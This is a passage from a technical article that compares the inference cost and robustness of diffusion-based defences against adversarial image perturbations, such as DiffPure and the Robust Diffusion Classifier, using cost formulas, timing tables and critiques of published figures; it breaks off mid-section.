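# The inference cost of diffusion-based defences against adversarial examples

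## Adversarial images, diffusion models and how inference cost is counted

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is an image classifier, which can label a photograph correctly and then give it a quite different label after a change to the pixels that a person would not notice. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues note in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) that the accuracy of ordinary classifiers under attack is often close to 0%, even when the changes are very small.

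One family of defences runs each image through a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, before giving it a label. These defences have some of the best reported results against adversarial images, but they need a lot of computation at inference, the stage at which a trained model handles new inputs. An ordinary classifier runs one network once per image, while a diffusion defence may run a much larger network a hundred or even ten thousand times.

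### Perturbations and their budgets

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x and succeeds if the classifier's top label for x + δ is wrong. Without a limit on δ, the attacker could swap in another picture, so every test fixes a budget, a maximum size for δ that should leave the true label unchanged. Researchers mostly measure size with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

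Most studies take their budgets from the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe in *RobustBench* (2020). On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

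A change that stays within one of the ℓ∞ budgets can exceed the ℓ2 budget, and vice versa. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Changing every colour value in a 224×224 ImageNet image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. Conversely, changing a single colour value by half its full range stays within the ℓ2 budget but exceeds both ℓ∞ budgets.

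### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

In principle, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size, since the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack and report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. The most widely used attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the classifier's error responds to each colour value, changes every value slightly in the direction that raises the error, brings the result back within the allowed perturbation, and repeats. AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard test, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the previous ones failed to get misclassified.

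An attack can miss a perturbation that would fool the classifier, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. For a given image, a certified defence provides a proof that no perturbation up to some radius changes the label, and certified accuracy is the share of images that the defence both labels correctly and certifies to that radius. With diffusion defences, the proof relies on random sampling, so it holds at a stated confidence. Carlini and colleagues reached 71.1% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. This figure can't be compared with a robust accuracy in the forties at ℓ∞ 4/255 to judge which defence is stronger, because the two figures cover different sets of perturbations and neither set contains the other.

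### Adversarial training, the one-pass alternative

Any defence that needs a lot of computation has to compete with adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and trains it on the perturbed images. All of the extra computation happens during training, so at inference the network runs once per image, like any other network of its architecture.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ℓ∞ 8/255 correctly labels 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of images under AutoAttack. On ImageNet at 4/255, 30 models average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy. The ImageNet models' clean accuracy is on average 8.5 percentage points lower than that of undefended networks with the same architecture.

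Adversarially trained classifiers can also be weak against attacks they weren't trained on. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, quote results for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy was 49.0% under an ℓ∞ attack, 19.2% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1, and 4.8% under an attack that slightly warps the image. This drop is a major reason to clean the image instead of hardening the classifier, since developers train the cleaner without assuming a particular attack.

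Whether diffusion defences have overtaken adversarial training depends on which classifiers one compares. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet for their diffusion defence and call it a record even when adversarial training methods are included. That can't be right in general, because the average for Bunzel's 30 ImageNet models is higher. The claim is more plausible if the comparison is limited to adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a mid-sized classifier that many of these studies use. The best of these in Nie and colleagues' 2022 comparison reached 37.89%.

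### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Its forward process takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes in random Gaussian noise, a little more at each of (typically) 1,000 levels, until nothing of the picture is left. At level $t$ the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. No network takes part in this, and the formula goes to any level in one jump, so the forward process costs next to nothing.

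The reverse process is the computationally demanding part. To train a network for it, the developer samples an image, a noise level $t$ and some noise, has the network predict the noise from the noisy image $x_t$ and $t$, and penalises the squared error. The trained network then starts from a noisy image and removes the noise in steps. Each step uses the network's noise estimate to estimate the clean image, then takes a weighted average of that estimate and the current image to get a slightly less noisy image, $x_{t-1}$. Each forward pass through the network is one denoiser call. A basic step needs one call, though some numerical methods use two per step.

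Generating a picture from pure noise takes many steps because the early guesses are poor. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used 250 steps for their best ImageNet pictures and could go down to 25 with some loss of quality. A defence starts further along. It adds enough noise to drown the perturbation while leaving the subject of the picture recognisable, and denoises from there. DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, takes many small steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. But the very first call already yields a guess at the whole clean picture, so a defence can also stop after one, as Carlini and colleagues' does. (A third design, the diffusion classifier, drops the separate classifier and scores how well each possible class explains the image.)

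### What one denoiser call costs

ADM, Dhariwal and Nichol's network for 256×256 ImageNet pictures, has 554 million parameters. That is about 22 times as many as ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million according to PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation. The difference in computation is much larger. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) gives 1,120 billion operations for one forward pass of ADM, while PyTorch lists 4.09 billion for ResNet-50. A single denoiser call therefore takes about 274 times as many operations as the entire classification.

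Operation counts are ambiguous because some people count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while others count them as two. The ResNet-50 figure uses the first convention, as *ResRep* (2020), a paper on shrinking networks, states. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet family, counted the same way. The ADM figure appears to use this convention too. Dhariwal and Nichol calculate that a chip doing 120 trillion operations a second could at best train their network on 17.9 images a second, or 6.7 trillion operations per image. Doubling 1,120 billion multiply-adds, then tripling the result to allow for the backward pass of training, gives the same number. The two counts behind the factor of 274 therefore seem comparable, apart from a modest difference in image size (ResNet-50 takes a 224×224 crop).

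The two ratios differ so much because a convolutional network reuses the same parameters at every position in the image, so its work grows with resolution while its parameter count stays fixed. A classifier can shrink the image as it goes because it only has to output a label, but a denoiser has to output something the size of its input. Peebles and Xie report two versions of their diffusion network that have the same 675 million parameters and differ only in how finely they divide the image. The coarser version needs 7.4 billion operations per pass, and the finer one needs 118.6 billion.

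Latent diffusion models need less computation because they first compress the picture with a separate network, then add and remove noise in the compressed version. At 256×256, the ones that Peebles and Xie highlight need 104 to 119 billion operations per call, roughly 25 to 29 times a ResNet-50 pass, before counting the compression. The ratio of denoiser to classifier computation depends just as much on the classifier. In Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the denoiser is smaller than the classifier, with 50 million parameters compared with 87 million.

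### The cost formula

Most of the defences fit one formula:

$$\text{cost per prediction} = n \times (s \times \text{cost of a denoiser call} + \text{cost of the classifier})$$

Here $n$ is the number of noisy copies of the image that the defence processes, and $s$ is the number of denoiser calls per copy. Dividing the defence's total inference cost by that of one classifier pass gives the cost multiple, $n(s r + 1)$, where $r$ is the compute for one denoiser call, measured in classifier passes. An adversarially trained network has $n = 1$ and $s = 0$, so its multiple is 1. For a diffusion classifier, the $+1$ term is dropped and $s$ includes the calls for all the classes scored.

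The strongest defences raise $n$, $s$ or both. Purification by repeated denoising raises $s$. Randomised smoothing, the technique behind the certified results, raises $n$ because it classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies to certify each ImageNet image and 100,000 for each CIFAR-10 image. The table shows the formula's results, in arithmetic operations, for a ResNet-50 with either ADM or LDM-4 as the denoiser. LDM-4 is a latent model that uses 104 billion operations per call.

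| Noisy copies (n) | Calls per copy (s) | Denoiser calls in all | Cost multiple with ADM | Cost multiple with LDM-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 275 | 26 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 27,400 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 2.7 million | 260,000 |

With ADM, the classifier accounts for very little of the inference compute, so reducing the total requires a lower $n$ or $s$, or a smaller denoiser.

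### Four ways to count

Papers report cost in four units, and the cost multiples differ between them because each unit measures something different. The number of denoiser calls is the easiest to count and doesn't depend on hardware, but it leaves out the size of the network. The number of arithmetic operations includes the size of the network but leaves out how much of the chip the work keeps busy. Latency is the time from one image going in to its label coming out, and throughput is the number of images a chip processes per second in large batches. Both depend on how much of the work can run in parallel.

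Whether denoiser calls can run in parallel matters a great deal when comparing defences. Processing ten thousand copies of an image with one call each takes the same number of calls as processing one copy with ten thousand. The copies are independent, so an operator with enough chips can shorten the wait by processing them all at once. Extra hardware does little to speed up the single copy, because each reverse step needs the output of the one before it.

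Chips also run well below their rated speed, and the shortfall varies with the code and the batch size. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their 256×256 network at 25% of the theoretical rate with simple code and four images per chip, and at 36% with better code and eight images. A small classifier working on a single image leaves most of a modern chip idle, so the latency multiple for one image will tend to be lower than the multiple in operations. Time is also not always proportional to the number of steps. Nguyen and colleagues timed two earlier purification methods, both from the same family of diffusion models, on one H100 chip. The one with 100 steps took 4.13 seconds per ImageNet picture, and the one with 200 steps took 15.88 seconds, nearly four times as long.

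Carlini and colleagues report a throughput of 825 CIFAR-10 images per second at a batch size of 1,000, but their ImageNet time is ambiguous. They give a latency of "1.5 seconds per image" at a batch size of 32 on an A100 chip, for one denoiser call plus the classifier. This is probably the time for the whole batch, because it looks too slow for one image. Based on Dhariwal and Nichol's figures, a full training step with nearly the same network takes about 0.16 seconds per image on an older chip, and a forward pass takes only about a third of that. The reported latency is about 30 times longer than that forward pass, a factor close to the batch size, though different numerical precision and a heavy classifier could explain some of the gap. Certifying one picture with 10,000 copies would take about four hours if the 1.5 seconds is per image, or about eight minutes if it is per batch.

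## Purification by repeated denoising

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022, and later purifiers are usually compared against it. It purifies a single copy of the image, so $n = 1$ in the cost formula, and nearly all of its computation goes into the reverse steps. It takes between 75 and 150 reverse steps in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments.

### The three stages of DiffPure

DiffPure measures noise by a time $t$ that runs from 0 (the original image) to 1 (almost pure noise), and the defender picks a level $t^*$ in between. The first stage takes the received image, which may carry a perturbation, and adds noise up to $t^*$ in a single step, using the forward formula from diffusion training. At $t^* = 0.1$ the image keeps about 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on the diffusion model's −1 to 1 scale for colour values. A perturbation of 8/255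 is about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise on each colour value is typically about five times as large.

The second stage runs the reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0. DiffPure treats this as a stochastic differential equation, which describes something that drifts in a definite direction while random noise jostles it, and solves it numerically in steps of length $\Delta t = 0.001$. Each step replaces the current image $x$ with

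$$x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,[x + 2s_\theta(x,t)]\,\Delta t + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,\Delta t}\;z$$

Here $\beta(t)$, the rate at which the forward process adds noise, rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, and $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The score $s_\theta$ is the direction that increases the noisy image's probability fastest. It is the diffusion network's noise estimate, rescaled and with its sign flipped, so each step needs one denoiser call. In the third stage, an ordinary classifier labels the result.

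The fresh noise matters a good deal. Nie and colleagues also tried a deterministic version of the reverse process with the same network and the same $t^*$, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%. (Both figures come from their own attacks. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, got DiffPure down to 46.84% with a better one.)

### How much noise to add

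The case for adding noise rests on a theorem. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to time $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of attacked images after the same treatment. Nie and colleagues show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, can only shrink as $t$ grows:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,D_F(p_t\,\|\,q_t) \le 0$$

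$D_F$ is the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the gradients of the two log-densities. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. The result holds for any attack.

However, the theorem doesn't specify how much noise is enough, and DiffPure adds far too little to erase the perturbation. If an attacker uses the whole CIFAR-10 budget and changes every colour value by 8/255, the perturbation has a length of about 3.5 on the −1 to 1 scale. At $t^* = 0.1$ that shrinks to 3.3, but the noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the perturbation is still about ten standard deviations long. Reducing it to one standard deviation would take a $t^*$ of about 0.5, where the image keeps only 28% of its contrast and the noise is almost at full strength. DiffPure therefore relies on the denoiser not rebuilding the perturbation, even though a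 trace of it remains in the noisy image.

A second theorem covers the opposite risk, that too much noise destroys the content. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most

$$L + C_\delta\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1} + C_s\,\gamma$$

Here $L$ is the length of the perturbation, $\gamma$ is half the integral of $\beta$ up to $t^*$, $C_\delta$ depends on the number of colour values and on $\delta$, and $C_s$ is an upper bound on the size of the score. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, so adding more noise raises the bound on the error.

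This bound is very loose. For a CIFAR-10 image at $t^* = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, the middle term alone is about 27, roughly eight times the length of the largest allowed perturbation. The proof separates out the denoiser's contribution with the triangle inequality, so denoising can only add to the bound. The bound is smallest at $t^* = 0$, where there is no purification. It explains why $t^*$ can't be too large, but it doesn't help find the best value.

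Nie and colleagues therefore chose $t^*$ by experiment. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. They settled on 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks and 0.075 against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and on 0.15 for ImageNet. On CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, they gave the attacker a larger budget of 16/255 and used 0.4 and 0.5. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.03% at $t^* = 0.075$ and 89.02% at 0.1. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 96.09% for the same type of classifier without purification. The larger $t^*$ needed against larger perturbations therefore lowers clean accuracy and requires more computation.

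The accuracy loss comes from images that end up in the wrong class. Nguyen and colleagues call this purification error and illustrate it with a distribution that has two peaks, one per class. A sample that starts at one peak can pick up so much noise that the reverse process moves it to the other. Zhang and colleagues followed 14 attacked images that a reverse-only variant of DiffPure failed to correct. The classifier's average confidence in the true label declined during denoising and collapsed after about 90 steps.

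### Seconds per image

With a fixed step length of 0.001, the number of denoiser calls is $1{,}000 \times t^*$, so the cost grows linearly with the amount of noise. Nie and colleagues checked whether a step length of 0.0001, with ten times as many calls, would improve robust accuracy, and it barely made a difference. They timed the defence on one image at a time, using a V100 chip:

| Data and classifier | No purification | $t^* = 0.05$ | $t^* = 0.1$ | $t^* = 0.15$ |
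|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.055 s | 5.12 s (93×) | 10.56 s (190×) | 15.36 s (278×) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.062 s | 5.58 s (90×) | 11.13 s (179×) | 17.14 s (276×) |

Excluding the classifier's time, each reverse step takes about 0.10 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 seconds on ImageNet. *FlowPure* (2025), which compares several purifiers, likewise found that the inference time of nearly all of them depends mainly on the number of network evaluations. Nie and colleagues concede that DiffPure is too slow for real-time tasks and suggest faster sampling. Later purifiers such as NADD take fewer steps.

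A denoising step takes almost the same time on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, even though an ImageNet picture at 256×256 has 64 times as many pixels, probably because the CIFAR-10 denoiser leaves most of the chip idle when it works on a single small image. If so, an operator could purify a batch of CIFAR-10 images in not much more time than one, and the time per image would be well below the latency for a single image. Batching would help less on ImageNet. One call to ADM, the denoiser that DiffPure uses there, takes 1,120 billion multiply-adds, so the chip was already doing about 20 trillion operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately.

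### Why the same defence is 190 or 12,700 times as expensive

DiffPure's overhead looks much larger in operation counts than in these timings. Mei, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, report 14.26 trillion operations for DiffPure and 1.12 billion for ResNet-18, a small classifier. DiffPure therefore uses about 12,700 times as many operations as ResNet-18, a ratio 67 times the latency ratio of 190 at $t^* = 0.1$.

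Part of the gap comes from the choice of base classifier. The latency figure is relative to WideResNet-28-10, which is much larger than ResNet-18. The larger network has 28 convolutional layers and a widening factor of 10, and *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) notes that computation grows with the square of that factor. *GoogLe2Net* (2023) lists it at 5.25 billion operations. Adding up the layers gives about 5.24 billion multiply-adds for WideResNet-28-10 and 0.56 billion for ResNet-18, so *GoogLe2Net* counts a multiply-add as one operation, while Mei and colleagues count it as two. In their unit, WideResNet-28-10 needs 10.5 billion operations, which reduces DiffPure's multiple from 12,700 to about 1,360.

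That leaves a factor of about seven between the increase in operations and the increase in latency. This is probably because each layer of a small classifier finishes so quickly on a single image that the GPU is idle between layers for much of the time.

This probably explains only a small part of the difference, though. Zhang and colleagues also timed WideResNet-28-10 on a V100, and got 0.006 seconds instead of 0.055. In their tests, DiffPure at $t^* = 0.1$ took 5.77 seconds, about 960 times as long. The operation multiple is only 1.4 times that. The remaining factor of five lies between two measurements of the same defence, with the same type of classifier and the same model of chip. If the 0.055 seconds included some one-off set-up work, that would account for most of this factor.

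| Basis of comparison | Base classifier | DiffPure | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, ResNet-18 | 1.12 billion | 14.26 trillion | 12,700 |
| Operations, WideResNet-28-10 | 10.5 billion | 14.26 trillion | 1,360 |
| V100 latency, WideResNet-28-10 (2024 timing) | 0.006 s | 5.77 s | 960 |
| V100 latency, WideResNet-28-10 (2022 timing) | 0.055 s | 10.56 s | 190 |

These calculations assume that the 14.26 trillion operations refer to $t^* = 0.1$, the setting behind the DiffPure accuracies that Mei and colleagues quote. With 100 denoiser calls, that would be about 143 billion operations per call, which seems high for 32×32 images. If the count covers more than 100 calls, both operation multiples are too high, and the idle-chip effect may be smaller still.

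The ImageNet results provide a check that doesn't depend on this count. With ADM and ResNet-50, 100 denoiser calls take about 27,400 times as many operations as the classifier, but the latency multiple in Nie and colleagues' table is only 179. The base classifier is the same in both cases, so the whole 150-fold gap comes from ResNet-50 running slowly for its operation count, whether because of an idle chip or set-up time.

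*CLIPure* (2025) reports another multiple, 6,167. It times DiffPure at 2.22 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an RTX 4090 and its base classifier, CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, at 0.00036 seconds. Across the three sets of CIFAR-10 timings, DiffPure's time varies by a factor of less than five and the base classifier's by a factor of about 150, so the seconds are a much better guide than the multiples when comparing papers. The seconds still depend on the software. *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which describes another diffusion purifier, reports that optimising the purifier's implementation cut the time for one CIFAR-10 image from 64 to 7 seconds.

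### Repeating the purification

Lee and Kim found that purifying an image several times in a row raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Their defence runs eight cycles, each of which adds noise to the previous cycle's output and then removes it. Using less noise in the early cycles worked best in their trials. On ImageNet they use four cycles of 30 steps, two of 50 and two of 200, for a total of 620 denoiser calls. On CIFAR-10 the last two cycles have 125 steps each, which reduces the total to 470.

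They then repeat the entire procedure ten times with different random noise and combine the predictions. An ImageNet image therefore needs 6,200 denoiser calls ($n = 10$ and $s = 620$ in the cost formula). With ADM and ResNet-50, the defence takes about 1.7 million times as many operations as the classifier alone, not far below the 2.7 million for certifying an image with 10,000 noisy copies.

Nguyen and colleagues timed the eight cycles at 46.98 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure. The eight cycles took 11.4 times as long because they used 6.2 times as many steps and each step took nearly twice as long, possibly because of the implementation. Their figure of 620 steps covers only one of the ten repetitions. All ten would take almost eight minutes in sequence, or about 47 seconds in parallel on ten chips.

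*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a similar slowdown on cheaper hardware. On an RTX 3090, Lee and Kim's method took over 60 minutes for 100 images, more than 7,200 times as long as the ResNet classifier, which took 0.5 seconds.

The gain in robustness is modest for so much computation. Under the same attack on ImageNet, Lee and Kim measured 42.15% robust accuracy for their defence and 38.71% for DiffPure. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison reached 39.11% with a single pass. The tenfold repetition probably contributes little to the 42.15%. When they tested repetition separately on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed about the same. The main benefit was to clean accuracy, which rose by 8.17 percentage points with 40 repetitions at a high noise level.

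### Guiding the denoiser

Another way to improve purification is to steer each reverse step. COUP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, tries to keep the image away from the boundaries between classes, where a small drift can change the label. It skips the initial noising and runs the reverse process directly on the received image, replacing the score with

$$s_\theta(x,t) + \lambda\,\nabla_x \log \max_y \hat{p}(y\,|\,x)$$

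The added term is the direction that increases the classifier's confidence in its currently favoured class, and $\lambda$ sets its weight (1 worked best). An ordinary purifier runs the classifier once, at the end. COUP also needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier at each of its roughly 100 steps to compute this term.

On a V100, COUP took 7.66 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at $t^* = 0.1$, a third more than DiffPure's 5.77. The increase was 27% at $t^* = 0.05$ and 29% at $t^* = 0.15$. Some of the variation is measurement noise, because without its guidance COUP makes as many denoiser calls as DiffPure but still took 6.93 seconds at $t^* = 0.1$. The overhead is fairly small because the classifier is small compared with the denoiser. Other purifiers adjust the image to maximise its likelihood under the diffusion model. *FlowPure* notes that this requires gradients through the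 diffusion network itself, so each evaluation takes more computation.

It isn't clear that guidance improves robustness. COUP scored 73.05% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.64% for DiffPure, but Zhang and colleagues computed the attack's gradients in the same way as the original DiffPure tests, which had overstated DiffPure's robustness. Nguyen and colleagues also object in principle that if the perturbation has already misled the classifier, guidance pushes the image further into the wrong class.

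GDMP, an earlier purifier, uses a different form of guidance, which pulls the image back towards the received input at each step to preserve its content. Under a stronger test, Lee and Kim measured 38.44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without this guidance and 24.06% with it. Robust accuracy was 6.88% when the guidance used a measure of structural similarity instead of squared error. The received input contains the perturbation, so pulling the image towards it can put back what the denoiser has removed.

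## Diffusion models used as the classifier

A purifier passes its output to an ordinary classifier, which any remaining perturbation can mislead. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) observed that attacked images denoised by DiffPure still showed the right class but kept enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier. Their Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) uses the diffusion model itself, rather than a separate classifier, to measure how well each class explains the image.

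### Scoring each class

RDC needs a class-conditional diffusion model, which takes a class $y$ as an extra input when it predicts the noise in an image. Being told "cat" helps the network if the picture shows a cat and hinders it if the picture shows a truck, so the prediction error tends to be lowest for the right class. RDC noises the image to each level $t$, asks for a prediction under each class, and averages the squared errors:

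$$L(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of noise levels, or timesteps, and $w_t$ is a weight for each. Up to a constant, $-L(x,y)$ is a lower bound on $\log p(x\,|\,y)$, the log-probability of the image given the class. Bayes' rule then turns the scores into class probabilities. If all $K$ classes are equally common, the result is

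$$p(y\,|\,x) = \frac{e^{-L(x,y)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-L(x,k)}}$$

Suppose there are three classes and three timesteps, and all the weights are 1. The errors below are invented:

| Class | Error at low noise | Error at medium noise | Error at high noise | Average $L$ | $e^{-L}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.082 | 66.5% |
| Dog | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.030 | 24.5% |
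| Truck | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.011 | 9.0% |

The classifier used nine denoiser calls to assign the label "cat". To change the label to "dog", an attacker has to close a gap of 1.0 between two averages, each taken over every noise level.

The formula is exact if the lower bound is tight, or if it is off by the same amount for every class, since a common factor cancels. In practice the scores are not close to true log-probabilities. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, compares several sets of weights on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 94.92% with the weights used to train the network, but only 44.53% with the weights that the likelihood bound prescribes, so Bayes' rule motivates the method without fully explaining why it works.

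### Moving the image first

Scoring alone gives 93.55% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 35.94% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255. Chen and colleagues calculated that an ideal diffusion model would reach 100% robust accuracy. However, their ideal model has minimal error on the test images as well as the training images, so it has in effect memorised the test set. The real network's denoising error on attacked images was much larger than the ideal model's, which suggests that its scores for those images are unreliable.

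RDC therefore moves the image towards higher probability before scoring it, a step called likelihood maximisation. It looks for an image $\hat{x}$ near the received image $x$ that the diffusion model finds easier to denoise:

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(\hat{x}_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \eta$$

The network gets no class label at this stage because the defender doesn't know the true one. RDC takes five gradient steps with $\eta$ set to 8/255, the same as the attacker's budget. A smaller $\eta$ may not undo the perturbation, and a larger one can move the image into another class.

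### The K × T cost

Each call to the diffusion model scores one class at one timestep, so scoring $K$ classes at $T$ timesteps takes $K \times T$ calls. With the usual $T = 1{,}000$, that is 10,000 calls for CIFAR-10's ten classes and a million for ImageNet's 1,000. If each ImageNet call took as many operations as a call to ADM, labelling one image would take about 274 million times the computation of a ResNet-50 pass.

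Chen and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the number of denoiser calls, and the most effective was a multi-head network. A normal denoiser's last layer outputs three colour channels of predicted noise for one class, while theirs outputs $3K$ channels, three for each of the $K$ classes. One call then scores every class, so the total falls from $K \times T$ calls to $T$.

This network was hard to train. With the ordinary diffusion objective it reached only about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because all the classes shared the same internal features and got almost the same predictions. Training it directly to classify raised test accuracy to 82.48%, but robust accuracy was 0%, which suggests that the robustness comes from learning to denoise and not from the architecture. Training succeeded with distillation, in which each output learns to copy the original network's prediction for its class.

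They also tried using fewer timesteps. In a test on 100 images, this barely changed clean accuracy but considerably lowered robust accuracy, so they kept all of them. For likelihood maximisation, however, they found that each gradient step could use one randomly chosen timestep instead of all 1,000. This cut that stage from 5,000 calls to five and raised robust accuracy. They attribute the improvement to the added randomness smoothing out the small irregularities that an attack exploits.

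The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with times in seconds per image on an RTX 3090. The call counts follow from their formulas with $K = 10$, $T = 1{,}000$ and five maximisation steps.

| Defence | Denoiser calls | Seconds | Clean accuracy | Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 0 | 0.01 | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
| DiffPure, $t^* = 0.1$ | 101 | 0.60 | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% |
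| Maximisation, then an ordinary classifier | 5 | 0.10 | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Scoring only | 10,000 | 9.76 | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| RDC, all timesteps in each maximisation step | 15,000 | 12.26 | 93.16% | 73.24% | 80.27% |
| RDC, one timestep in each maximisation step | 10,005 | 9.86 | 88.18% | 80.07% | 84.76% |
| RDC, multi-head | 1,005 | 1.43 | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |

Scoring takes about 1 millisecond per call, compared with 6 milliseconds for DiffPure. Scoring is probably faster because its calls don't depend on each other and can run in parallel, unlike DiffPure's reverse steps.

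With the multi-head network, ℓ∞ robustness drops by 4.4 percentage points and clean accuracy rises by 1.7, although Chen and colleagues describe both as intact.

### What the calls bought

The main result is 75.67% robust accuracy, 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. It comes from 512 test images, so the standard error is about 1.9 points. A one-pass network has since almost matched it. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 review reaches 75.28% at the same perturbation budget, with higher clean accuracy.

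Most of the ℓ∞ robustness comes from the five maximisation steps, which give 71.68% in a tenth of a second when followed by an ordinary classifier. Replacing that classifier with 1,000 multi-head scoring calls adds 4 percentage points against ℓ∞ attacks and 7 against ℓ2 attacks, but takes 14 times as long.

RDC's advantage is larger against attacks not used in adversarial training. Under an attack that warps the image, RDC kept 89.45% accuracy, while the ℓ∞-trained network kept 2.93%. I find this gap less impressive than its size suggests, because the same attack left the scoring-only version at its clean accuracy of 93.55%.

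 That means it fooled the classifier on no additional images, so it may simply have been a poor attack on this kind of model.

The main tests used AutoAttack with an approximate gradient. The attack runs the maximisation steps as normal, but computes the gradient as if they left the image unchanged. Exact gradients needed so much memory that Chen and colleagues could compute them only for a version with one maximisation step. On that version, the exact attack left 69.53% robust accuracy and the approximate one 69.92%. This suggests the approximation works well for one step, but it could be worse over five. Another attack, which looked for perturbed images to which the diffusion model already assigns high probability, was weaker and left 77.54%.

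There is some reason for caution about the maximisation stage. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked another purifier that raises an image's likelihood under a diffusion model, using full gradients averaged over 20 random runs. The purifier's robust accuracy was 13.28% at ℓ∞ 8/255. They didn't run this attack on RDC because it would have taken too much compute.

Evidence from other datasets is more limited. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RDC reached 53.12% robust accuracy, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network, but the test used only 128 images. On a version of ImageNet with classes merged into nine groups, RDC led by 1.8 points on 256 images, a difference of four or five images. It scored only one class from each group, so this test avoided the million-call problem.

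### Where "thousands of times" comes from

Li and colleagues write that RDC needs thousands of times the inference cost of diffusion-based purification. Their appendix puts it at several hundred times the cost of ADBM, their own purifier, which takes between one and five reverse steps. The ratio depends on which version of each defence one counts:

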